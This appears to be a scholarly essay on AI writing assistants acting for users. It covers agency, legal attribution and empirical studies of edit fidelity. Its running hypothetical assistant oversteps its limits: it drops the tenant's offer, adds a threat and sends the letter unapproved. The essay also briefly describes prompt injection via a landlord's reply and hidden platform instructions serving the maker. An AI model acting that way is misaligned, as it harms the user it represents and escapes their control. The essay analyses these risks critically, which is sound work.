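Stable instructions make the assistant's behaviour more uniform, but they are text too, and the rest of the input can still affect what the model does. If the landlord's reply contains the sentence "Confirm that the tenant accepts the delay", the model might treat it as an instruction to follow rather than as something the landlord wrote. Neither memory nor fixed instructions remove that risk. Tools help in a different way, because software can log the commands sent to them, so the tenant can at least find out what the assistant sent and when.

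Perrier and Bennett present no measurements and accept that how much these defects matter is largely an empirical question. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that the character is steadier in editing than in some other uses, though an assistant with a steady character might still keep the tenant's offer in one draft and drop it in the next. One of Perrier and Bennett's comparisons also weakens their case. They say that companies, which have no bodies either, get a stable identity from institutions such as the law. Makers could do something similar for their assistants by labelling versions, keeping logs and telling users when the model changes. The assistant's judgement might still vary, but the tenant would know whether the same version made the promise and sent the letter.

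### The writer and the machine together

*The Writer In-between* (Yaghoobian, 2025) argues that the writer and the tool form a whole, and that this whole, rather than either part, does the writing. The argument also covers older tools. Nietzsche, who took up the typewriter when his sight was failing, remarked that writing tools also work on our thoughts. The point about influence is fair, but it is less convincing as an account of who acted. The pair exists only while the two are working together, and only the tenant wanted the heating repaired. If the pair sent the letter, the tenant would be complaining about something that included the tenant.

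*Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) summarises a more limited claim that Andy Clark and David Chalmers made in 1998. They argue that if a process would count as cognitive when a brain carries it out, it still counts when part of it happens outside the head. In their example, Inga remembers the address of a museum, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in his notebook. On this view, Otto is still the agent, but the notebook is part of his mind, provided that it is reliable and accessible and that he trusts it.

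A folder of the tenant's old letters might qualify on the same terms. A system that generates new sentences is a harder case, because these criteria assume that the outside resource contributes nothing of its own. The less users notice a passive tool, the more directly it seems to carry out their intentions. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo contrast this with a smart racket that adjusts a player's movements during a game. The player may feel that the action flows without interruption while the racket is changing the shot, so ease of use is no longer good evidence that an action came entirely from the user.

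Barandiaran and Almendros introduced the idea of midtended agency for cases like this. In midtended agency, the machine intervenes while the person is still working out what to do or say. They distinguish it from assisted agency, in which a person states an intention and the machine carries it out, for instance by summarising a text in French for a five-year-old, and from extended agency, in which something like a notebook supports a process that the person directs. Writers both produce sentences and check whether those sentences express what they meant. Both activities used to belong to the writer, but a language model can now take part in either.

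The letter that the assistant rewrote and sent was not midtended. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo require the person to adopt the machine's contribution and keep some sense of authorship over the result, but the tenant had not seen the threat. Suppose instead that the tenant is typing the letter and gets as far as "If the heating is not working by Friday, I will" without having decided what to do. The words "withhold this month's rent" appear in gray, and the tenant thinks they sound right and presses Tab.

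In Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo's own example, a speaker trying to describe the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's writing can't find the word. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and the speaker gratefully uses it. The speaker already had an opinion and needed only a word for it, whereas the tenant had not yet decided what to do. Their account covers both cases because it depends on whether the person adopts the suggestion, and they allow that people may do so out of laziness, trust or fear that their own standards are lower than the machine's.

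They also suggest that people often accept words they would have used anyway, given more time or a clearer head. An assistant that could draw on everything the tenant had ever written might predict those words very well. But if the tenant had not made up their mind, there may be no fact about what they would have written, and so nothing for the assistant to predict.

If the tenant reads the sentence, understands it and decides to send it, the threat is the tenant's own intentional act, just as it would be if a friend had suggested it. If the tenant presses Tab out of habit without taking in the words, they have still accepted the text, but they have not yet intentionally threatened the landlord. Asked why they threatened to withhold rent, they could truthfully say they hadn't realised they were doing so, which in Anscombe's terms means the threat wasn't intentional.

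The case is harder when a tenant understands the sentence but would have accepted almost any sensible ending. If the gray text had read "contact the council", the tenant would have pressed Tab just as readily. The threat is still the tenant's to defend, but the software's suggestion did much to determine it. Experiments on writers' control try to measure their sense of authorship, but that would not reveal the suggestion's influence, because the tenant might feel like the author of either ending. A more informative experiment would give undecided writers different suggestions at the same point in a letter and measure how often their decisions changed to match.

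## What does acting on a user's behalf require?

The letter reached the landlord from the tenant's address, with the tenant's name at the bottom. The landlord will want to know whether it binds the tenant, regardless of how philosophers divide its authorship. Lawyers have long had to answer questions like this because people have always sent others to speak for them.

### Messengers and representatives

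Civil-law systems, such as Germany's, distinguish between a messenger and a representative. A messenger carries a declaration that somebody else has made. For example, a child who takes a note to the baker ordering two loaves doesn't need to be able to read it. A representative makes a declaration in another person's name, as when someone sent to buy "enough bread for six" has to decide what to order. Under section 164 of LawEuro's *German Civil Code (BGB)*, a declaration made in the principal's name, within the limits of the representative's power, takes effect directly for and against the principal.

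German law treats a messenger's mistakes differently from a representative's. According to MTR Legal's *Legal Lexicon*, if a messenger garbles a declaration, the law attributes the garbled version to the sender, who may then contest it. A representative who goes beyond the power granted generally doesn't bind the principal unless the principal approves the act afterwards.

The assistant was acting as a messenger when it corrected "would of", since the mistake made no difference to the tenant's declaration. Sharpening the tone was mostly a messenger's work too, because a translator also chooses words without deciding what the client is asking for. But a change in tone can also change the content. Rewriting "Could you look at the heating?" as "I require you to repair the heating by Friday" keeps the request for a repair but adds a deadline.

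The tenant wanted to include the offer to wait until the end of the month, so if the assistant was acting as a messenger, it failed to deliver the whole message. If the tenant had left the terms to the assistant, dropping the offer would have been a representative's decision. The tenant had said nothing about rent for a messenger to garble, so only a representative could have made the threat on the tenant's behalf. A messenger waits for the sender to hand the letter over, but the assistant sent it before the tenant had done so.

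Most German legal writers apply the rule about garbled messages only to accidental changes. They treat a messenger who knowingly changes the message like a representative without authority. So if software can do anything knowingly, it could matter legally whether the assistant dropped the offer knowingly or by accident.

German lawyers have not agreed on how to classify software that acts for a user. *Using AI agents in a legally compliant manner*, from the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, argues that an AI agent cannot be a representative, because a declaration requires human will, but is more than a messenger, because it has some scope to decide. *When AI agents and agentic AI go shopping*, a guide from the law firm Härting, treats the software as a kind of tool and attributes its statements to whoever uses it. This leaves open when the user makes the declaration. If it happens at set-up, the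 tenant declared in advance whatever the assistant might later write, but if it takes a further human step, such as a click on "send", a letter sent without that step contains no declaration by the tenant. *A legal analysis of human and electronic agents* (2004) compared four ways to classify such declarations under German law, and the summary of *AI-Contracting* (2026) still describes the questions as unresolved.

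### Authority

In the United States, courts often turn to the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of case law that isn't itself binding. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency is a fiduciary relationship, one that carries a duty of loyalty. It arises when one person indicates to another that the other should act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. The tenant can instruct the assistant and switch it off, which is a kind of control. But software can't consent to anything, as *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* points out.

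The Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. DeMott explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that an agent must be a person, which includes companies and other bodies that can hold rights and owe obligations. A program is legally comparable to a typewriter or a fax machine, even if it malfunctions unexpectedly. DeMott therefore rejects comparing a malfunctioning program to an employee who goes on a "frolic" of their own, for which the employer may not be liable. The tenant could not avoid responsibility for the letter by saying that the assistant had gone on a frolic.

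Unlike a typewriter, however, an AI writing assistant can add threats to what the tenant writes, and the law of human agents is still a useful measure of what the tenant should be able to expect from it. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* treats that law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet.

An agent has actual authority to do what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done. This authority can go beyond the literal instruction. In an example from *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, a boss tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although other services would have cost $100 or $75. Because the matter was urgent and the boss gave no other directions, the assistant probably had implied authority to choose the more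 expensive service.

A human secretary told to correct the tenant's letter and make it firmer could reasonably have chosen stronger verbs. Whether the secretary could also have deleted the offer is debatable. The secretary could hardly defend the belief that the tenant wanted to threaten the landlord, or wanted the letter sent without reading it first. Connecting an email account made sending possible but didn't authorize it, just as having a key to the office doesn't authorize an employee to sign its contracts. The test applies at the moment of acting, so the assistant would have lacked authority to make the threat even if the landlord had repaired the heating the next day.

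Apparent authority depends on what the other party reasonably believes, and that belief must come from something the principal did. DeMott describes a 1917 case in which Thomas Edison's company sent an agent to hire singers for recitals that promoted its recordings. The company had privately told the agent to make the singers' pay depend on the revenue from each recital, but the agent promised them payment unconditionally, as was usual in the trade. The court held the company to the promise. Like the singers, a landlord would not know about a private instruction, such as a setting in the tenant's account that forbade threats.

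DeMott contrasts this with a case from 2006. A man using an email address at a company's domain agreed to buy old railway cars, and his cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. The seller sued the company and lost, because giving someone an email address shows that the company has some connection with them, but not that they may buy railway cars in its name.

The tenant's personal address is better evidence than a company's domain, but it is evidence that the tenant wrote the letter. The landlord will normally assume so, and will therefore have no belief about an agent's authority. If the letter were labeled as coming from the tenant's AI assistant, the question of authority would arise, and the landlord would have to point to something the tenant had done that suggested the assistant could discuss rent on the tenant's behalf.

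The tenant also shouldn't ignore the letter after finding it in the sent folder. Under the American Law Institute's rules, a person can be liable for a transaction they never authorised if they knew others believed it was theirs and took no reasonable steps to correct them, and if someone justifiably relied on that belief to their detriment. A short email to the landlord would be a sensible precaution.

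### Turning duties into requirements

A human agent has to follow the principal's lawful instructions, stay within the authority granted, act loyally and pass on relevant information. An agent who fails to do so may have to pay damages or lose their pay, but an AI assistant isn't paid. Kolt (2026) argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways to control agents, might not work on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* is more optimistic, because developers can try to build in the behaviour these duties are meant to produce.

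For obedience, the assistant first has to grasp the instruction, including how far "make it firmer" goes. It also has to respect limits, and here the developer need not rely on the model. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* puts much of its trust in the interfaces through which programs ask other programs to do things. A mail service can refuse to send anything that the user hasn't confirmed, whatever the model generates. It can't so easily tell a threat from a firm request, so limits on content still depend on a model's judgement. (When an assistant should stop and ask is a question about latitude, which comes later.)

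Even if an assistant has no interests of its own to put first, it needs some model of the tenant's interests to be loyal. These include getting the heating repaired and staying on good enough terms with the landlord to keep the flat. The companies behind the assistant also have interests, which it may put ahead of the user's. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* gives another example, in which a user asks for a record player costing no more than $450. The agent buys one for $350, although another shop sells the identical model for $300, because the agent's maker has a deal with the more expensive shop. The purchase meets the user's request, but the user pays $50 more than necessary.

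The paper identifies the same risk in OpenAI's published rules of February 2025, which required models to put the platform's and developer's instructions before the user's. Suppose a letting agency offered tenants a free writing assistant with a hidden instruction to steer them away from withholding rent. A tenant might get a polite, competent letter and never find out what it left out. Human agents may serve two sides only if they tell both beforehand and deal with each in good faith. Under the American Law Institute's rules, they must also disclose facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgement. A vague line in the assistant's terms of use would probably not meet that standard.

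Software has an advantage in reporting because ordinary code can log every edit and email without relying on the model, whereas a person can hide what they did. The log doesn't show why the assistant made a change, though, and the assistant's own explanation may be invented, as the experiments on stated reasoning showed. A complete record can also be useless. If the deletion of the offer is nineteenth in a list of thirty changes, mostly to commas and spelling, the tenant will probably miss it. The assistant would have to report first that it had removed an offer and added a threat, which requires recognising which changes matter to the tenant.

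The assistant must also stop when told. A principal can withdraw an agent's authority at any time, and the withdrawal takes effect when the agent has notice of it. A stop button can give that notice, but its signal may not reach the system if the user is offline.

Authority can also end without anyone withdrawing it, when circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer want the act. Suppose the tenant has told an inbox assistant to send a sterner letter every Monday until the heating works. The landlord repairs it on Saturday, and the plumber confirms this by email. A human secretary would not send Monday's letter, but an assistant that followed only the schedule would, and a stop button would not help a tenant who had forgotten the instruction. Switching off the assistant also does not notify the landlord. If the landlord reasonably believes that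 the assistant still speaks for the tenant, its apparent authority can outlast its actual authority.

### How the law attributes the output

Legislators have mostly avoided deciding whether software is an agent by attributing its actions to people. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute that most US states have adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that starts an action or responds to one without a person reviewing it. DeMott notes that the official commentary calls such an agent a machine and a tool. Under Ohio's version, reproduced by Trellis, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. If the landlord also used an assistant, and the two programs agreed on a repair date and a month's reduced rent, the lack of a human reader would not by itself prevent a contract.

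The newest international text, a model law on automated contracting, addresses unexpected results more directly. It was published by the United Nations commission on trade law (UNCITRAL, 2025) and binds nobody until a country enacts it. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise the action is attributed to the person who used the system "for that purpose". The accompanying guide says this should be the person with the strongest link to the action, and relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The person need not have known what the system was doing, and an unexpected result alone does not prevent attribution.

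The tenant's link to the letter still looks stronger than the maker's, even if the tenant used the assistant to edit a letter and not to send one. An optional article would offer more protection. It stops the other party from relying on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. The tenant might meet the first condition. The second is much harder to meet, since the landlord could not tell from a well-written letter that its sender had never seen the threat. It would be easier to meet if the letter had demanded a rent of zero for life, because the landlord could hardly claim to have taken that seriously.

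Courts have heard few such disputes. The best-known is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024. A chatbot on the airline's website had told a customer that he could get a discount, and the airline later refused to give him one. As *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* recounts, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected this argument, treated the chatbot as part of the website, and found the airline negligent for giving the customer wrong information.

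The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a business that provided a chatbot to its own customers. A private person whose purchased assistant misbehaves has been less obviously careless. Still, Air Canada's argument was always likely to appeal to companies. Chopra and White, legal theorists quoted in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, have argued that there will eventually be nothing to gain from denying legal personality to software with enough power to act. The paper replies that granting it would give companies a new way to limit their liability.

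California has since blocked a version of that defence by statute. As of January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still use other defences, including that the system didn't cause the harm.

A user's permission may not be enough for an assistant that has to work through somebody else's website. In 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, whose agent shops on Amazon for its users. Amazon accuses Perplexity of covertly entering customers' accounts and disguising the agent's activity as human browsing. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* reports that Amazon has won a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while the case continues. A landlord who takes repair requests through an online portal might likewise try to keep assistants out.

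### Who says what the letter says?

Suppose the assistant had also falsely written that the tenant first reported the fault in November. Even if the law attributes that sentence to the tenant, the tenant may not have asserted it.

Philosophers have studied a similar case in spokespeople. When a press secretary announces a company's results, the company has announced them. On Kirk Ludwig's account, the secretary's words count as the company's because the people involved have given the secretary that role. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel argued in 2022 that machines can fill such a role. On their view, an artificial speaker can be a proxy through which its human creators perform speech acts, even if it has no intentions of its own.

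A writing assistant sends words for its user, not for its creators. Nobody would say that the creators told this landlord about November. The proxy account works well if the tenant reads the letter and sends it, or knowingly lets the assistant report the history of the fault. It works badly for the letter actually sent, because the tenant had not made the assistant a spokesperson. Similarly, a press secretary who invents a merger hasn't announced one for the company, though the company may have to deal with the consequences.

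The assistant does not seem to have made the assertion itself. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn propose two conditions for a system to make assertions: its outputs must have the function of describing things, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. The sentence about November plausibly meets the first condition. The second seems unmet, because a landlord who discovers the falsehood will trust the tenant less, while the assistant loses nothing and the landlord may not know it exists. Keshet's point about commitment supports the same conclusion, since the assistant has not made itself answerable for the claim.

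So nobody may have asserted the sentence when it was sent, even though the landlord was right to read it as the tenant's. Lying requires knowing what one is saying, so it would be unfair to call the tenant a liar, though reasonable to ask for a correction. A tenant who learns of the sentence and doesn't correct it comes close to asserting it.

### Why an assistant cannot be an author

Scholarly publishers had to settle the same question when researchers began to list ChatGPT as a co-author. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many medical journals follow, expects authors to contribute substantially to the work, help draft or revise it, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for it. A writing assistant can do much of the drafting, but the committee said in 2023 that chatbots should not be listed as authors because they can't be accountable for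 the work. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, took the same position, adding that AI tools can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright because they have no legal standing.

An assistant has never been able to answer for its work, which distinguishes it from authors whose work journals publish after they have died. Those authors could answer for their work when they did it, and a living co-author can normally speak for the paper.

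This reasoning does not depend on how much of the text the assistant wrote. A model could write every sentence of a paper and still not qualify as an author, while a researcher who wrote half a page and takes responsibility for the whole paper does. UNCITRAL similarly observes that, in intellectual property, establishing authorship ordinarily means linking an AI system's output to a person, though questions of creativity can complicate this.

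### Does acting for someone take an agent?

If the law can attribute the letter to the tenant without deciding whether the assistant is an agent, acting for someone may not require agency in the philosophical sense. Vending machines sell drinks for their owners, and nobody thinks they have intentions. Binding the user therefore requires only that the law attribute the assistant's act to them. But a letter full of nonsense could also bind the tenant, and the assistant would not have represented the tenant well. To do a representative's job, it has to fit its actions to the instruction, the facts and the tenant's interests, and adjust when these change. This is close to what the causal test for agency requires.

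In *Social Agency for Artifacts*, Symons and Abumusab (2024) offer an account of agency that suits acting on a user's behalf. They argue that chatbots are agents in a minimal, social sense because they intervene in conversations and relationships and adjust what they say to social norms. This kind of agency doesn't require consciousness or intentions, and it doesn't make a chatbot an appropriate target for praise or blame. Symons and Abumusab also deny that users' impressions can settle whether a chatbot has agency, because they expect people to ascribe too much of it to chatbots, which developers encourage by having them say "I".

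One reading of *Defining Agency* applies its three conditions to conversation. On this reading, a chatbot is a distinguishable party to a conversation, shapes the exchange, and follows norms. One example is Sparrow, a chatbot with 23 built-in rules for ethical conversation. This reading is too generous, because Barandiaran and colleagues wanted norms that matter to the system's own survival, and Sparrow's developers wrote its rules. But a representative can work well with norms that come from someone else. A good representative pursues the principal's goals and sets its own aside, so an assistant could be fully capable of the work while failing the enactive test for agency.

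Symons and Abumusab also explain why it can be useful to call something an agent without blaming it. After a crash involving a car on autopilot, investigators have to separate the software's decisions from the driver's before they can divide responsibility between the driver and the developer. The tenant has to make the same distinction to complain to the assistant's maker. "I asked for a firmer letter, and your product chose to threaten my landlord" identifies a choice the tenant didn't make, which would be hard to describe if the assistant were treated as a mere tool, like a typewriter.

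Their account is weaker on what people expect of someone who stands in for another. They discuss an announced Google feature that would attend meetings for a user and deliver the user's main points, and ask whether colleagues would accept it. A colleague might object even if the software made every point correctly, because a human stand-in can answer questions, make a promise and be held to it. In the tenant's case, UNCITRAL's model law leaves claims against the provider to be decided under other law, and *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* predicts that the terms of service will disclaim any promise that the software works perfectly. A tenant who lets an assistant act as a representative may therefore have to answer for its choices, with much less recourse than they would have against a human representative.

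## Do writing assistants keep to what writers mean, and do writers stay in control?

The letter to the landlord is invented, so it can't show how often a real assistant drops an offer or adds a threat. Researchers have started to measure fidelity, meaning how closely an assistant's text keeps to what the writer meant and asked for. In several experiments, they also ask writers how much control they felt they had, and the answers often don't match what happened to the text.

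### A grammar edit that changed the argument

The experiment closest to the tenant's case is in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026). It used 86 essays for or against self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their draft after an expert commented on it, so the essays show how people change their own writing in response to feedback. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and tried five instructions: improve the essay generally, make minimal edits, correct only the grammar, complete it, or expand it.

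One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku was supposed to fix surface errors without changing the content, but it reversed the student's reason to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It still concluded that America was not ready, so the reason now counted against the conclusion. It also dropped "perhaps" and added that the country should wait until it could "truly reap their advantages".

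The model also had the expert's comments, which could be about content as well as wording. The comments might explain some of the additions, such as a new clause about production costs, but it is hard to see how they would explain the reversal. The researchers picked out this one example, so it shows that such an edit can happen but not how common it is.

Abdulhai and colleagues compared all the essays using sentence embeddings. A separate model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Each list is a point in a space with many dimensions, which the researchers reduced to two to plot it. An arrow from the first draft to the revision shows how far the text moved and in which direction.

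The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions, while the models' were longer and mostly pointed the same way, into an area of the plot that contained no human essay. Requests to complete or expand an essay moved it furthest, but Abdulhai and colleagues also report worrying shifts when they asked only for minimal or grammatical edits. Claude Haiku, which produced the reversed sentence, moved the essays least of the three models.

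This is good evidence that the models' edits were larger than the students' and shared a direction. For the grammar edits, the comparison even favours the models, because the students were free to change their arguments and the models were not. But an embedding responds to wording and tone as well as to claims, so finding out whether an essay still makes the same claims requires comparing them directly. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31–56% and used 40–87% more adjectives. An essay might move a long way on the plot mainly because it now sounds like a report. Conversely, swapping "perks" and "cons" reverses an argument but changes so few words that the essay might hardly move on the plot.

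### Neutral essays and extreme ones

Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Chance decided which 55 of them could use GPT-4o-mini, in any way they liked. Of these, 28 generated little or none of their text with it, and the other 27 used it extensively. Another model then judged whether each essay argued for, argued against or stayed neutral. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the extensive users than among the 45 people who had no assistant. (This is a relative increase. A proportion of 30%, for example, would rise to about 51%.)

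However, extensive use of the model wasn't randomly assigned. People without a strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let a model write the essay, and they might have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing all 55 with all 45 would avoid this problem, because those groups were formed at random. The result is consistent with the assistant having blurred people's opinions, but it doesn't establish that it did.

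In a third part of the paper, Abdulhai and colleagues study reviews of scientific papers submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, which forbids reviewers to generate reviews with AI. A detection program had classified 21% of the reviews as AI-generated. The researchers took about 9,000 papers that had one review by a person and one by a model. The people were 32% more likely to praise a paper's clarity, and the models were 136% more likely to comment on whether others could reproduce the work. The models' scores averaged 4.43 and the people's 4.13, a much smaller difference than the "full point" mentioned in the study's abstract. These differences matter for science, but we can learn less from them about whether the models kept to what reviewers meant, because nobody knows what the reviewers who used a model thought of the papers, or whether they had read them.

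In another large experiment, the assistants made people seem more opinionated, not less. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 1,501 British adults write about political proposals. For each proposal, the writers rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph from one of these three inputs, and the writer edited it until it reflected their opinion. More than 10,000 other people, who didn't know AI was involved, rated the paragraphs.

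The AI-assisted paragraphs made people seem 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident and 23.4 points more informative on a 100-point scale than their own writing did. The effects were largest when the model had only the numerical rating, but they persisted when it had the writer's whole paragraph and an instruction to "rewrite" or "improve" it, which is roughly what the tenant asked for.

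The two results are compatible if the models argue for whichever side the writer gives them and cover both sides when the writer gives none. Röttger and colleagues always told the models what the writer thought, while someone writing about money and happiness could ask for an essay on the question without giving a view. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the two studies used different topics and measures.

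Röttger and colleagues use "distortion" to mean a difference from how writers came across in their own words, but those words may not fully convey what the writers think. Someone with firm opinions who writes hesitantly may seem milder on paper. When writers preferred the AI paragraph, just over half said it reflected their opinion better than their own attempt. The effect on confidence was much larger for people whose own paragraphs sounded unsure (about 18 points) than for those who already sounded confident (under 3 points). Some of what looks like distortion may therefore be help that people wanted. But the assistants also made writers seem more extreme, which writers clearly said they did not want.

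Readers also responded to the difference. In a follow-up with 802 people, readers divided 20p between themselves and a paragraph's writer, who could return some of it. They gave about 1.6p more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. In another follow-up, with 7,996 people, AI-assisted paragraphs shifted readers' opinions 1.4 points more on a 100-point scale. Both effects were strongest where the AI paragraph differed most from the writer's own. A landlord might take an AI-assisted letter more seriously, which would help the tenant if it made the right demand but hurt them if it didn't.

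### Twenty edits to the same document

An inbox assistant or document editor may change the same file many times before anyone reads it closely. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) simulated this in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, using 19 models and real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, music notation and recipes.

It is hard to mark an edited document automatically when there is no correct version to compare it with. Laban and colleagues got round this by using edits that can be undone. In one task, the model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it then merges the files back into a single one in date order. If s is the original document, t the changed one and ŝ the reconstruction, then

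t = LLM(s; forward instruction)

ŝ = LLM(t; backward instruction)

score = sim(s, ŝ)

A perfect editor would recover the original and score 1. A model that changed nothing would also score 1, so the score is only meaningful if the model attempts the edit. Laban and colleagues checked that the models were not taking such shortcuts.

The function sim is different for each field. For a recipe, a program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips and compares them, with weights of 40%, 40% and 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, but changing it to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score. Laban and colleagues also tried general-purpose similarity measures, which explained at most 25% of the variation in the scores from sim. This is another reason to be cautious about interpreting how far an essay moves on an embedding plot.

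Each run had ten of these round trips, or 20 edits. The table gives the average percentage score for the three best models and for GPT-4o, an older model.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The three best models lost about 25% on average, and the average across all 19 was about half. The loss varied between documents, and most of it came in sudden drops. Round trips that lost at least ten points accounted for about 80% of the total, and in between the models often reproduced the document almost perfectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one such drop in 38% of its runs. Someone who found no errors in the first few edits could easily miss a later one that did the damage.

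Weaker models mostly lost content by deleting it, as with the tenant's offer. The best models more often kept an item but got it wrong, which is probably harder to spot. Laban and colleagues also tested four models with simple tools for reading files, writing them and running code. These models scored about six points lower on average with the tools than without them, partly because they tended to rewrite whole files when they could have used code to make targeted changes.

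The headline figure overstates the risk to a tenant with a short letter and one request. With documents of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 97.3% after two edits and 91.4% after 20. But the score only measures whether content survives. If an assistant added a threat to the letter and kept everything else, the score might barely drop, depending on what the program for that field checks.

After their paper attracted a lot of discussion, the three researchers clarified their claims in Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. They describe the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking between steps, and say it did not measure whether users got what they wanted. They add that commercial products can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialised tools, which their simple set-up lacked. They report a loss of roughly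 19–34% for strong models, and under 1% for Python code. That range seems to include more of the original results rather than correct them, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had lost 19% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had lost 34%.

The scores are for models from March 2026 and earlier. Scores for OpenAI's models rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, so newer models may well do better. Having fewer sudden drops would matter more to users than a higher average score. Laban and colleagues found that the stronger models had improved in this way, making about as many small errors as the weaker ones but failing seriously later and less often.

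### When the assistant speaks first

In all these experiments, the writer had something to say, or at least a question to answer, before the model produced its text. Many assistants also suggest text without being asked. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied how this affects the writing process. People wrote a post about whether social media is good for society, and whenever they stopped typing for about two seconds, an assistant based on GPT-3 suggested how to continue. The researchers had instructed the assistant to take a side. They analysed logs from 1,291 sessions and interviewed 19 writers straight after the task, while playing back a recording of their session.

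Writers usually think of an idea and then look for words. Bhat and colleagues found that writers using an assistant spent much of their effort reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them, often before they had worked out what they thought. A topic raised in a suggestion was much more likely to appear in the finished post. This held even after the researchers accounted for text that writers accepted directly, so writers were also developing the assistant's ideas in their own words. The writers told interviewers that they felt in full control because they could always change the text.

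An assistant can step in uninvited and still leave the wording to the writer. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026), 16 people created their own assistants and used them for a week. The writer decided what each assistant was for, such as finding weak evidence, and when it could step in, such as after a pause if a claim had no example. The assistant then put a suggestion beside the draft, and the writer could ignore it, take an idea from it or ask the assistant to make the change. People often ignored the suggestions to avoid losing their flow. When they did engage, they used the suggestions to find ideas and check their own work, and they minded the interruptions less if the assistant avoided telling them what to do. The study was small and had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the finished texts were closer to what the writers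 meant.

*Who Owns the Text?* tested an editor that makes suggestions only when the writer presses a button. In the study, 176 people wrote an email without help, a proposal with ordinary suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", the same kind of system presented as a writing coach. On a seven-point scale, people felt less ownership of the proposal (by about 1 point) and the cover letter (by about 0.85) than of the email, and they found the assisted writing took less effort. Giving suggestions only on request was evidently not enough to preserve the feeling of ownership, although the unassisted text was always an email, and people may feel less attached to proposals and cover letters anyway.

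For half of the participants, the suggestions imitated a sample of their own writing. These people felt about 0.43 points more ownership of their text than the others, even though they took about five percentage points more of it from the assistant.

Where advice appears can also affect writers' sense of control and ownership. *AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) compared an ordinary chat window with a system that attaches each comment to the passage it is about. Writers using the attached comments made more targeted revisions and reported more control and ownership, but used more mental effort. Their feeling of control may have had a better basis than in the earlier interface study by Carrera and colleagues, since they were making the changes themselves. In that study, changing only the system's appearance shifted where writers expected control.

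### Do warnings or explanations help?

People may accept a writing assistant's bad suggestions because they don't understand the software. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, tested whether an explanation helps. They had 48 people with little experience of writing assistants write a cover letter under time pressure. Half first saw a video on how to use the assistant, and the other half saw one that also explained how it works. The researchers had planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some of the suggestions to see who would catch them.

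People who had seen the explanation understood the system better and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. They also tended to accept more of the faulty suggestions. Rismani and colleagues think that understanding the system may have made people trust it too much. That is plausible, but the sample is small, and a pilot with eight people had pointed the other way. In the pilot, 11% of the suggestions accepted by people with the explanation contained errors, against 22% for the others. The study is stronger evidence that explanations don't reliably help than that they do harm.

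Warning writers did not help either. In a follow-up study with 669 new writers, Röttger and colleagues showed some of them a message saying, for example, that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The message appeared before they edited the AI paragraph and again before they chose between the two versions. These writers made no more edits than those who saw no message, and were just as likely to prefer the AI paragraph. So a lack of warning is probably not the only reason writers accept the changes. They may know that the assistant tends to exaggerate but not notice it in a particular paragraph, or they may notice it and think the clearer writing is worth it.

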